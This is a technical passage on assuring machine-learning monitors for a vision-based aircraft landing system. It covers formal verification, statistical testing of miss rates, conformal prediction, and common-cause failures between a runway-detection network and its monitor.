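Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained classifiers whose confidence provably stays low throughout a small region around an unfamiliar image. The region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius ε. Their method passes ranges through the network instead of single values. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie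 between

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 0.9 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9.

Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit uₖₗ on how far the output for class k can exceed the output for class l. The theorem is that, for every image x′ in the region,

confidence(x′) ≤ maxₖ 1 / (1 + Σₗ≠ₖ e^(−uₖₗ)).

With two classes and both limits at 0.4, the confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. A detector with a threshold of 70% would then reject every image in the region.

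Training a whole classifier this way tends to make it less accurate. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, instead combined an ordinary classifier with a small second network, which estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar. With K classes, the combined probability of class k is

p(k | x) = q(x) c(k | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

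where c is the ordinary classifier. Since c can never exceed 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) q̄, where q̄ is the highest value that q can reach in the region. If K is 10 and q̄ is 0.2, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. Only the small network needs a calculation of ranges. The runway network reports a position and not a class, but its developers could use q alone as a detector.

Both groups of experiments scored the detectors by a guaranteed AUC, which is calculated by giving every unfamiliar image the highest confidence it could reach in its region. Suppose two familiar images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.2. The detector ranks all four pairs correctly, so the ordinary AUC is 1. If the unfamiliar images could reach 0.7 and 0.4, one pair would be in the wrong order and the guaranteed AUC would be 0.75. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour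 photographs, the guaranteed scores were well below the ordinary ones.

The radius for those photographs was 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Haze changes an image far more than that. If haze replaces 20% of a pixel's value of 0.3 with a pale grey of 0.9, the new value is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, a change of twelve times the radius. A certificate for one hazy image therefore does not extend to the same scene in slightly thicker haze, or to a different runway. It is mainly useful against deliberate attacks and slight sensor noise.

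### How large a network the tools can handle

These early methods relied on fairly crude calculations of ranges, and much better tools now exist. But in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) still judged formal verifiers too slow for real aerospace models and too limited to small, simple networks. They proposed estimating failure rates by sampling instead.

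That judgement about size is out of date. Researchers compare the tools every year in a competition where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 round had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 11 teams and 24 sets, as reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

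| Network | Fitted numbers | Inputs that can vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 in each of 45 networks | 5 | Settled all 186 problems |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | Settled all 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Proved 123 of 200 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | Not comparable | 8,112 | Proved 66 of 72 |
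| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Proved all 18 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | Disproved all 6 |

"Settled" means the tool either proved the property or found an input that breaks it. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16 but have a more complicated design, and the tool left more of their problems unsettled. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is possible.

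The small autoencoder from the runway example has 266,272 parameters and 4,096 inputs, so its size is well within the table's range. Engineers could plausibly prove that it rejects every image within a small radius of a given hazy one. A detector for colour images of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 inputs, which puts its input count between those of VGGNet-16, for which the tool proved every property, and the Collins network, for which every property was false.

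However, the regions in these problems are still tiny. For the vision transformers, each pixel value could change by 1/255. Another set of problems covers movements of an indoor camera, with shifts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas an aircraft on approach moves tens of metres every second.

The taxiing controller suggests a way to cover larger changes. The network under test includes a generator that turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into a camera image. The tool then only has to consider four inputs. Engineers could treat haze similarly by mixing a clear image x with a pale grey a:

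x(t) = (1 − t)x + ta.

The engineers would then try to prove that the detector rejects x(t) for every t from 0.3 to 0.6. Only t varies, and the proof would cover every haze strength between the tested values, which tests alone cannot do. However, it would apply only to one scene and this formula. Real haze thickens with distance, so the engineers would still have to show that the generated images are realistic enough.

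The 2026 competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for writing properties that can refer to several networks at once. Engineers want to prove that the runway network's error is within 14.5 metres whenever the detector accepts an image, a property that involves both networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of the new ACAS Xu problems that were available only in the new format. For the runway property, the engineers would still need the true position for every image in the region, which they have only for images they generate or have labelled.

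### Trusting the verifier

A verification tool can be wrong. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues found that the fourth-place tool gave 94 results that were incorrect or claimed a counterexample that was missing. The winner gave one such result, and the tools in second and third place gave none. The developers of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its record is impressive, but an assessor would have questions about how they controlled the work.

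The vision transformer results show why a clean score can be misleading. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner, and no other tool found a counterexample. But the proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also had 10 incorrect results elsewhere in the main track.

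An applicant who relies on such a proof has to qualify the tool under DO-330, and success in a competition does not qualify it. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check. The applicant might then need to qualify only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

The proof also has to apply to the software that runs on the aircraft. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but aircraft computers round numbers. If the threshold is 0.045, engineers can prove a stricter property, such as a score above 0.046, and then show that rounding never changes the score by as much as 0.001.

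### A clear rule with a few fitted numbers

A monitor can also use a human-readable rule with a few numbers taken from data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists good mathematical properties and easy interpretation among the advantages of linear models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results. However, these models perform poorly on complex problems or those with many inputs.

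For example, a dirty-lens monitor could measure the amount of edges E in an image and its contrast C, and accept the image only if

10E + 2C ≥ 1.2.

The three numbers are invented, but suppose engineers fitted them to data. Contrast, C, is the standard deviation of pixel values that lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 0.5. If E is at most 0.01, the left side is at most 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, and the monitor rejects the image. If E and C are both at least 0.1, the left side is at least 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the monitor accepts the image. These two calculations prove how the rule treats an unlimited variety of images, without a radius or a special tool.

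Engineers can prove a monitor's code correct separately from the numbers it uses. Scott and colleagues did this for a monitor that checks whether a drone is staying well clear of other aircraft. Its four distance and time thresholds are inputs to the program because they depend on the drone. CopilotVerifier proved in less than a second that, for any thresholds, the C program raises the alarm exactly when it should under the rule. Engineers could also make the three numbers in the lens monitor inputs, and would then not have to repeat the proof after refitting them.

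The engineers would, however, have to justify the new numbers. The proof about images with E of 0.01 or less is useful only if dirty lenses produce such images. The evidence for that figure is a single drone flight in which Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of tape. Real dirt, insects or ice might leave more edges in the image. The engineers need images taken through lenses with each of these on them, and a record of the runway network's errors on those images.

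Even a sound method of choosing a limit gives only a statistical result. Suppose engineers set a lower limit at the smallest edge value in 999 independent images from the intended operation. The chance that the next such image has an edge value below the limit is no more than 1 in 1,000, averaged over possible sets of 999 images. This controls false alarms in ordinary conditions but does not measure how many dangerous images lie above the limit.

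For a monitor that needs level A, a rule of this kind has a clear advantage over an autoencoder, because a proof can support the objectives for the rule's code and a reviewer can see how each fitted number affects the decision. But the rule's simplicity also limits what it can catch. A rule about edges and contrast may detect a blurred image, but it cannot distinguish sharp pictures of a taxiway and a runway. More measurements and fitted numbers might improve detection, but they would make the rule harder to understand and its limits harder to justify.

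## Measuring missed detections and false alarms

A proof can show that a monitor applies its rule correctly, but engineers have to measure how many dangerously wrong runway positions the rule accepts. They run the monitor on cases where the network made such an error and count how many it accepts.

### What a test without a miss shows

Suppose the monitor misses a share q of the network's dangerous errors. If engineers test it on n independent errors, the chance that it catches them all is (1 − q)ⁿ. A monitor that misses 1% of errors has about a 37% chance of catching every error in a test of 100, so a perfect score on that test is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

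The usual approach is to find the value of q at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when q is small, ln(1 − q) is about −q. After n clean cases, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than about 3/n of the errors. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the exact formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. For failure rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, it gives 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 cases, which they round up to 60, 600 and 1,500.

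The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the monitor misses one error and about 6.3/n if it misses two. Before the test, the engineers should fix both the monitor's threshold and the number of misses they will allow. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their threshold afterwards, at the value that just catches every under-age shopper, and acknowledge that this can make the result optimistic. This method can also cause many false alarms. In their simulation with 600 under-age shoppers, one bad age estimate raised the threshold to 26.9 years, and the software then sent 29% of the adults for a manual check.

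### A failure budget for the runway monitor

Assume that the runway network reports a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 flight hours. Wrong guidance is catastrophic in this example, so the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. An accident needs both a wrong position and a monitor that misses it:

10⁻⁵ × q ≤ 10⁻⁹, so q ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The monitor may therefore miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 (3/10⁻⁴) independent failure cases without a miss.

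The multiplication does not assume that the network and monitor fail independently, because q is the monitor's miss rate on the network's own errors. It assumes that the test errors resemble those in service. It also allocates the whole target to one combination of failures, whereas a real safety analysis would have to reserve part of it for other failures, such as a faulty switch.

The budget is much easier to meet for less severe conditions. These figures assume the same network:

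| Wrong guidance is | Target per hour | Share of errors the monitor may miss | Failure cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | All of them | None |

The network's assumed error rate also needs evidence. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous error. If the network were dangerously wrong once in 1,000 hours instead, the monitor could miss only one error in a million, and the test would need 3 million failure cases.

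The engineers could instead run the network and monitor together and look for undetected errors. Showing directly that the pair meets the target of 10⁻⁹ undetected errors per hour would take 3/10⁻⁹, or 3 billion, hours. Testing the monitor only on network failures would take just as long if the engineers had to collect 30,000 failures from normal operation, where one occurs every 100,000 hours on average. They save time only if they can find or produce realistic failures faster than they occur in normal operation.

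False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary approaches are plentiful. The example requirement allowed the monitor to interrupt at most one good approach in 200. About 600 independent good approaches with no interruptions, or about 950 with one interruption, would show that the monitor meets this requirement.

### Why longer testing does not solve the problem

Butler and Finelli (1993) did similar calculations for ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose maximum allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

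They also considered repairing a program after each failure and using the trend in failures to predict its reliability. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. A team that retrains its detector after every missed image faces the same problem, and retraining may also make the detector wrong on images it used to get right.

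A feasible amount of testing also cannot show that two parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures are 1,000 times more frequent than they would be if the parts failed independently, yet 100 years of testing would probably reveal none.

They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. Landing might seem to qualify. At one approach every two hours, there are 1.5 billion approaches in 3 billion hours. The last 3 nautical miles of each take about 77 seconds at 140 knots, so 10,000 computers simulating them in real time would finish in about four and a half months.

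Computing time is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. But the result would apply to simulated approaches, and a target of one in a billion leaves almost no room for differences between simulated and real approaches. If the simulator never includes low sun reflected from a wet runway, running a billion more approaches will not show how the monitor handles it.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Butler and Finelli see two options: accept a less demanding target or stop trying to measure such reliability by experiment. Ordinary software can rely on development assurance instead. An autoencoder falls short of the development assurance requirements from level C upwards, and test results cannot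 make up for that shortfall when the claimed reliability is so high.

### Why failure cases are scarce and alike

A network good enough to fly makes few dangerous errors, and deliberately provoking more in flight would be too dangerous. Hodge and colleagues note that some data for safety-critical systems are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Simulated and altered images can supply the missing data, but an assessor has to know what they represent. *LARD 2.0* (2026) observes that studies of camera-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe the operational design domain in detail.

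The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of failures in the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each test case must be as likely to appear in the test as in service. Suppose a monitor catches every failure caused by sensor noise but misses half of those caused by haze. If noise causes 90% of the failures in the test and haze causes the rest, the monitor misses 5% overall, but it would miss 45% in service if those shares were reversed.

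*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) separates the probability of a safety-related failure into two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure | in scope) × P(in scope) + P(failure | out of scope) × P(out of scope).

If the operator can guarantee that a component is used only within its scope, out-of-scope inputs add nothing to its error rate, and a representative sample from within the scope is enough to measure that rate. The developers of an out-of-distribution detector cannot assume this, because they built it for inputs from outside the expected conditions. They would need a representative sample of those unexpected inputs.

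A large set of images can also contain few independent cases. At ten images a second, 30,000 images are only 50 minutes of video, or about 39 approaches from 3 nautical miles. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway and the monitor accepts the first image, it will probably accept the next hundred too. Counting each approach as one case gives a limit of 3/39, or about 8%, instead of 1 in 10,000.

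### Results from the runway experiment

Dario and colleagues' runway experiment tested current monitors against the network's actual errors. The network was YOLOv5-n, a small ready-made object detector that they trained further on runway images. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. An error was a misplaced box, a missed runway or something else marked as a runway.

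Three monitors checked each image in turn: the ODD monitor for position and attitude, the four-property OOD detector, and a box monitor that read values near the network's output.

The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last column is the share of the network's errors that the monitor missed.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of errors missed |
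|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 77% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80% |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 80% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 63% |
| ODD and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 63% |
| OOD and box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 65% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 52% |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, since their combined total was almost the sum of their separate totals. Together they still missed 52% of the errors, about 5,000 times the 1 in 10,000 that the budget allows. They also rejected 39% of the network's correct answers. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, compared with the monitors' 48%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use.

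This test set could not have demonstrated the target even with a perfect monitor. It contains about 447 errors, so a monitor that missed none of them would still have an upper limit of 3/447, or about 0.7%, on its miss rate. If images of the same runway tend to fail together, the limit could be closer to 3/79, or about 4%.

The comparison with the budget is rough. The allowance of 1 in 10,000 comes from an assumed error rate and covers only dangerous errors, while the experiment also counted slightly misplaced boxes and missed runways, which may only cause a loss of guidance. It also judged each image separately. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that one wrong prediction should not directly cause a hazardous event in a well-designed system, and that persistent errors are more worrying. Using better monitors and counting dangerous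 approaches instead of errors in individual images might narrow the gap considerably, but the gap would have to shrink by a factor of thousands.

(There is also a small inconsistency in the results. Each image contains one runway, so the reported recall of 0.781 means that the network failed to find it correctly on 21.9% of images, which is more than the total error rate of 20.2%. The two figures may use different confidence thresholds, and an assessor should ask.)

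Dario and colleagues also ran the OOD detector and the box monitor on the altered test images at all three strengths. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the network's errors that both monitors missed, and the second is the share of its correct answers that at least one monitor rejected.

| Alteration | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12%, 82% | 1%, 98% | 0%, 100% |
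| Defocus blur | 57%, 42% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Fog | 52%, 46% | 19%, 81% | 3%, 95% |
| Frosted blur | 68%, 30% | 71%, 35% | 25%, 78% |
| Random noise | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

The monitors missed almost no errors only where they rejected nearly everything. The OOD detector made most of these rejections. Under the heaviest noise, the box monitor on its own missed 94% of the errors, perhaps because noise that causes the network to make errors also disturbs the internal values the monitor reads.

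The six cells with no missed errors (to three decimal places) contain about 7,500 errors in total, but these errors are not independent because they come from three kinds of artificial damage to the same 2,212 images. The monitors also rejected practically every image in these cells, so they made hardly any decisions. For both reasons, it would be meaningless to treat the errors as independent and calculate an upper limit on the miss rate, even though the result, about 1 in 2,500, would be not far from the target.

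### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a monitor's threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The engineers take N ordinary images that they did not use in training, calculate the detector's score for each, and sort the scores. If a new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 places in the order. Therefore

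Pr(s_new ≤ s₍ₖ₎) ≥ k/(N + 1),

where s₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest score. With 999 images and the threshold at the 990th score, the detector will accept at least 99% of new ordinary images on average, so false alarms are at most 1%.

The guarantee holds for any detector, even a useless one, however its scores are distributed. It requires only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new images is equally likely. A change of season or a new camera can break this condition.

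Unfamiliar images are not exchangeable with ordinary ones, so the guarantee does not cover them. Heavy noise might push every score above the threshold, so that the detector misses nothing. Thin haze might produce the same scores as clear air, and the detector would then accept about 99% of hazy images, including those on which the network is dangerously wrong. The 1% limit on false alarms would hold in both cases.

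To bound missed detections, engineers have to calibrate the monitor on failures. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, did this for a monitor that warns test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches half the force of gravity. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe flights, then used those flights to set the threshold. They repeated this with ten sets of flights and tested on 500 trajectories. The average share of unsafe flights the monitor missed stayed below their chosen limit.

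The guarantee from Feldman and colleagues applies only to aircraft whose parameters vary as they do in the simulation, so it doesn't cover behavior the simulation leaves out. The learned score did no better than a simple rule applied to the predicted sideways acceleration, although they expect it to be useful where nobody can write such a rule.

With N failures, the smallest miss rate that the method can guarantee without warning all the time is 1/(N + 1). That is about 2% for 50 failures, and a guarantee of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 failures. This is fewer than the 30,000 cases in the budget, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. If many teams each collected 50 independent failures and set a threshold that just caught them all, the average miss rate would be about 2%, but one team in 20 would have a monitor that misses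 more than about 6% of failures, which is again the 3/n limit. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee is much less relevant when the calibration set is small, and proposes a different one for such cases.

The method can also correct the guarded network's output. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarge the network's box so that it encloses the whole runway at a chosen rate. They measure how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted box on calibration images and add a margin to each side. For a total risk of 10%, they allot 2.5% to each side. The larger box helps a later stage find all four runway corners. However, the calibration uses boxes that the network has drawn around real runways, so it gives no protection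 if the network has chosen a taxiway.

### A check borrowed from satellite navigation

Satellite receivers can detect a faulty signal by checking whether all the signals fit a single position, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted it to runway corners. The check works like this:

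1. The network marks the four corners in the image and estimates how uncertain each one is.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from there and measures the mismatch, scaled by the uncertainties.
4. If the mismatch is above a threshold, the system rejects the answer.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. If the network's uncertainties are right, the mismatch exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.2 gives 1% false alarms. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and that its uncertainties might need to be about 20% larger. If so, the same threshold would give about 4% false alarms without that correction.

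Training used 10,093 LARD images, and testing used 1,261 others. The network used for the check placed the runway corners within 0.8 pixels on average. Shifting the far end of the runway by 184 metres, to imitate an observed failure, produced clearly larger mismatches than normal images did.

This result is promising, but it covers only one kind of fault at one size. That does not establish a miss rate, and Valentin and colleagues do not report one. As with the conformal threshold, the calculation controls only false alarms. Valentin and colleagues also point out that the check weakens when the corner errors are correlated, and cannot work if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network marks the corners of a parallel taxiway the same size as the runway, those corners fit a possible aircraft position and the check accepts them.

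### What a test set of failures needs

Before accepting a measured miss rate as evidence for a learned monitor, an assessor should check these points:

1. **The cases are dangerous errors.** In the runway example, that means a sideways error of more than 14.5 metres for more than a second, made by the version of the network that will fly. Kaakai and Raffi report an independent test of brightness and blur monitors on 11,000 images of car-part welds. The monitors detected 90% to 100% of the images with medium or heavy disturbance, but the test did not count how many wrong decisions about welds they caught.
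2. **The mix matches service.** The team should justify how often each kind of failure appears and report a separate miss rate for each. If some cases are artificial, it also needs evidence that real ones look similar to the monitor.
3. **The cases are independent.** The team should count approaches instead of images, and group approaches that share a runway or a spell of weather if they tend to fail together.
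4. **The rules are fixed in advance.** These include the monitor's threshold, the number of cases and the number of misses allowed. Nobody should have used the cases to train or adjust either the network or the monitor.
5. **A failed test needs new cases.** Once the team has used the missed errors to improve the monitor, they can no longer test it independently. A team that needs 30,000 cases may therefore have to collect them more than once.
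6. **The same monitor also faces ordinary approaches.** Otherwise it could pass by rejecting everything, as the two monitors nearly did on the noisy runway images.

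## Showing that the monitor does not fail together with the function

A team that cannot collect thousands of the network's errors may want to measure the network and the monitor separately and multiply their failure rates. The product is correct only if the two fail independently, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to miss an error on approaches where the network goes wrong than on others.

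Suppose the runway network outputs a dangerously wrong position on one in 10,000 approaches. To test the monitor, the team inserts false positions into recordings of all kinds of approaches, and the monitor misses 1% of these errors. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, or one undetected error in a million approaches.

Now suppose all the network's real errors occur in low sun or thin haze, which affect 1% of approaches, and the monitor misses half of the false positions in those conditions. (It still misses about 1% overall if it misses 0.5% of the rest.) The true rate is

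10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or one undetected error in 20,000 approaches. That is 50 times the product.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a general formula from earlier work:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each part fails on a particular approach. The covariance is positive if both parts tend to do badly on the same approaches. In the example it is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, so it accounts for nearly all the joint failures. It can be negative, for instance if the monitor works best in conditions where the camera performs poorly. Testing each part alone cannot determine the covariance, so the earlier failure budget used the monitor's miss rate on the network's errors.

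### What the network and monitor may share

Engineers can reduce the covariance by finding common causes, which are faults or conditions that could make both parts fail, and removing them. These are the main ones for a learned function and a learned monitor:

| Shared element | How it could defeat both | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Hazy images with wrong runway positions get into the set, so the network learns wrong answers and the detector learns that haze is normal | Collect the monitor's images on other flights or with another simulator, and store them separately |
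| Labels | An airport database has a runway edge in the wrong place, and both the network and a supervised detector learn from it | Have a second team label the monitor's images from survey data |
| Camera | Dirt on the lens hides a detail that both need | Give the monitor another sensor |
| Preprocessing | A program crops out the real runway before either part reads the image | Give the monitor the raw image |
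| Internal features | The network produces the same internal values for a taxiway and a runway, and the monitor reads only those values | Give the monitor its own network, or a rule that does not use the network |
| Hardware | A faulty processor corrupts both results | Use different processors with separate power supplies |
| Tools | A faulty converter alters both sets of weights | Use different tools, and compare each converted program with the original |

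The camera is the hardest part to separate between the function and its monitor. Dmitriev and colleagues required different hardware and different verifiers for their two sign networks, but still fed both from one camera. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) also takes the same inputs as the component it guards. An out-of-distribution detector can hardly avoid this, because it has to assess the same image that the network receives. A second camera would help if one lens were dirty, but fog would affect both.

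A monitor can avoid failing together with the function by using a different kind of sensor. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of checking the distance measured by a stereo camera against the distance measured by lidar, which uses laser light. Such a monitor checks the distance itself, so it does not need to decide whether the camera image is familiar.

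A monitor that reads the network's internal values is also risky, because a disturbance that causes errors in the network can cause errors in the monitor too. This may be why the box monitor did so badly on noisy images in the runway experiment.

A simple monitor can also have a hidden link to the function it checks. Suppose the landing system uses satellite navigation to choose which part of the image to crop. If the satellite position is wrong by 150 metres, the crop may contain only a parallel taxiway. The network then reports the taxiway as the runway, the monitor detects no disagreement between the network's output and the satellite position, and the aircraft lands in the wrong place. Engineers can find such a link only by tracing every input of the function and the monitor back to its source.

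### Programs written separately

Even if engineers separate everything in the table, the developers of the function and the monitor may make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each student worked from the same specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

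Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed in 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed in all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, these two programs would probably never have failed together.

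Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for this. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual mistakes more easily than shared ones.

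The experiment covered one task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system built from separate versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that separate versions are useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated what they did.

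### Correlated errors in neural networks

Neural networks also tend to make the same mistakes. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, because researchers can put the same questions to many of them:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same answer when both are wrong. In its largest comparison, of 349 models, a shared developer or architecture raised the agreement by about seven percentage points each. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors.
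- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models in forecasting events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
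- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in estimating quantities.

If each pair of n answers has correlation r, their average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. At r = 0.59, averaging the answers of 30 models is equivalent to averaging those of about 1.7 independent models.

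These figures show that separate development cannot establish independence, but they do not give the miss rate of a runway monitor. A detector and a runway network perform different tasks on an image, and the three monitors in the runway experiment mostly caught different errors. The value of choosing a different supplier is also uncertain, because the study of small models found no clear difference in correlation between models of the same family and others. A team that buys its detector from another company still has to measure how often the detector misses the network's errors.

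### When a better network makes the monitor worse

The monitor's miss rate can also change even if the monitor itself does not. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this with a simulated self-driving car. A neural network drove the car, and a rule-based monitor detected obstacles with its own lidar and applied the brakes.

The team saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. It then replayed each run with the monitor, which could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. Here are the results for the second and fifth versions in two of the four traffic conditions.

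| Traffic | Network version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove better than version 2, but the car crashed more often with version 5 when the monitor was active. The extra training had removed many of the errors that the monitor could handle and left more of those it could not. If the team had assumed that the monitor was as effective with version 5 as with version 2, they would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by an average of 39% across the four conditions.

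The car was far worse than any real product, and the simulation did not allow the monitor to cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only that the effect can occur. They conclude that developers have to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

The same thing could happen with the runway network. Suppose it makes 100 dangerous errors in a million approaches. Eighty are sudden jumps, and a learned monitor catches them all. In the other 20, the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, and the monitor catches half of these, so 10 errors get through. The team then retrains the network on the images that the monitor rejected. The jumps disappear, but taxiway errors rise to 30. The network now makes 70% fewer errors, but if the monitor still catches half of the taxiway errors, 15 get through instead of 10.

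*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends retraining on data that a monitor has flagged, and says this will make the system safer in the long run. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on the monitor's alerts might reduce its coverage further. This could happen in the runway example, because the flagged images contain none of the errors that the monitor misses. A team that retrains this way should also look for missed errors by other means, such as comparing recorded flights with surveyed positions.

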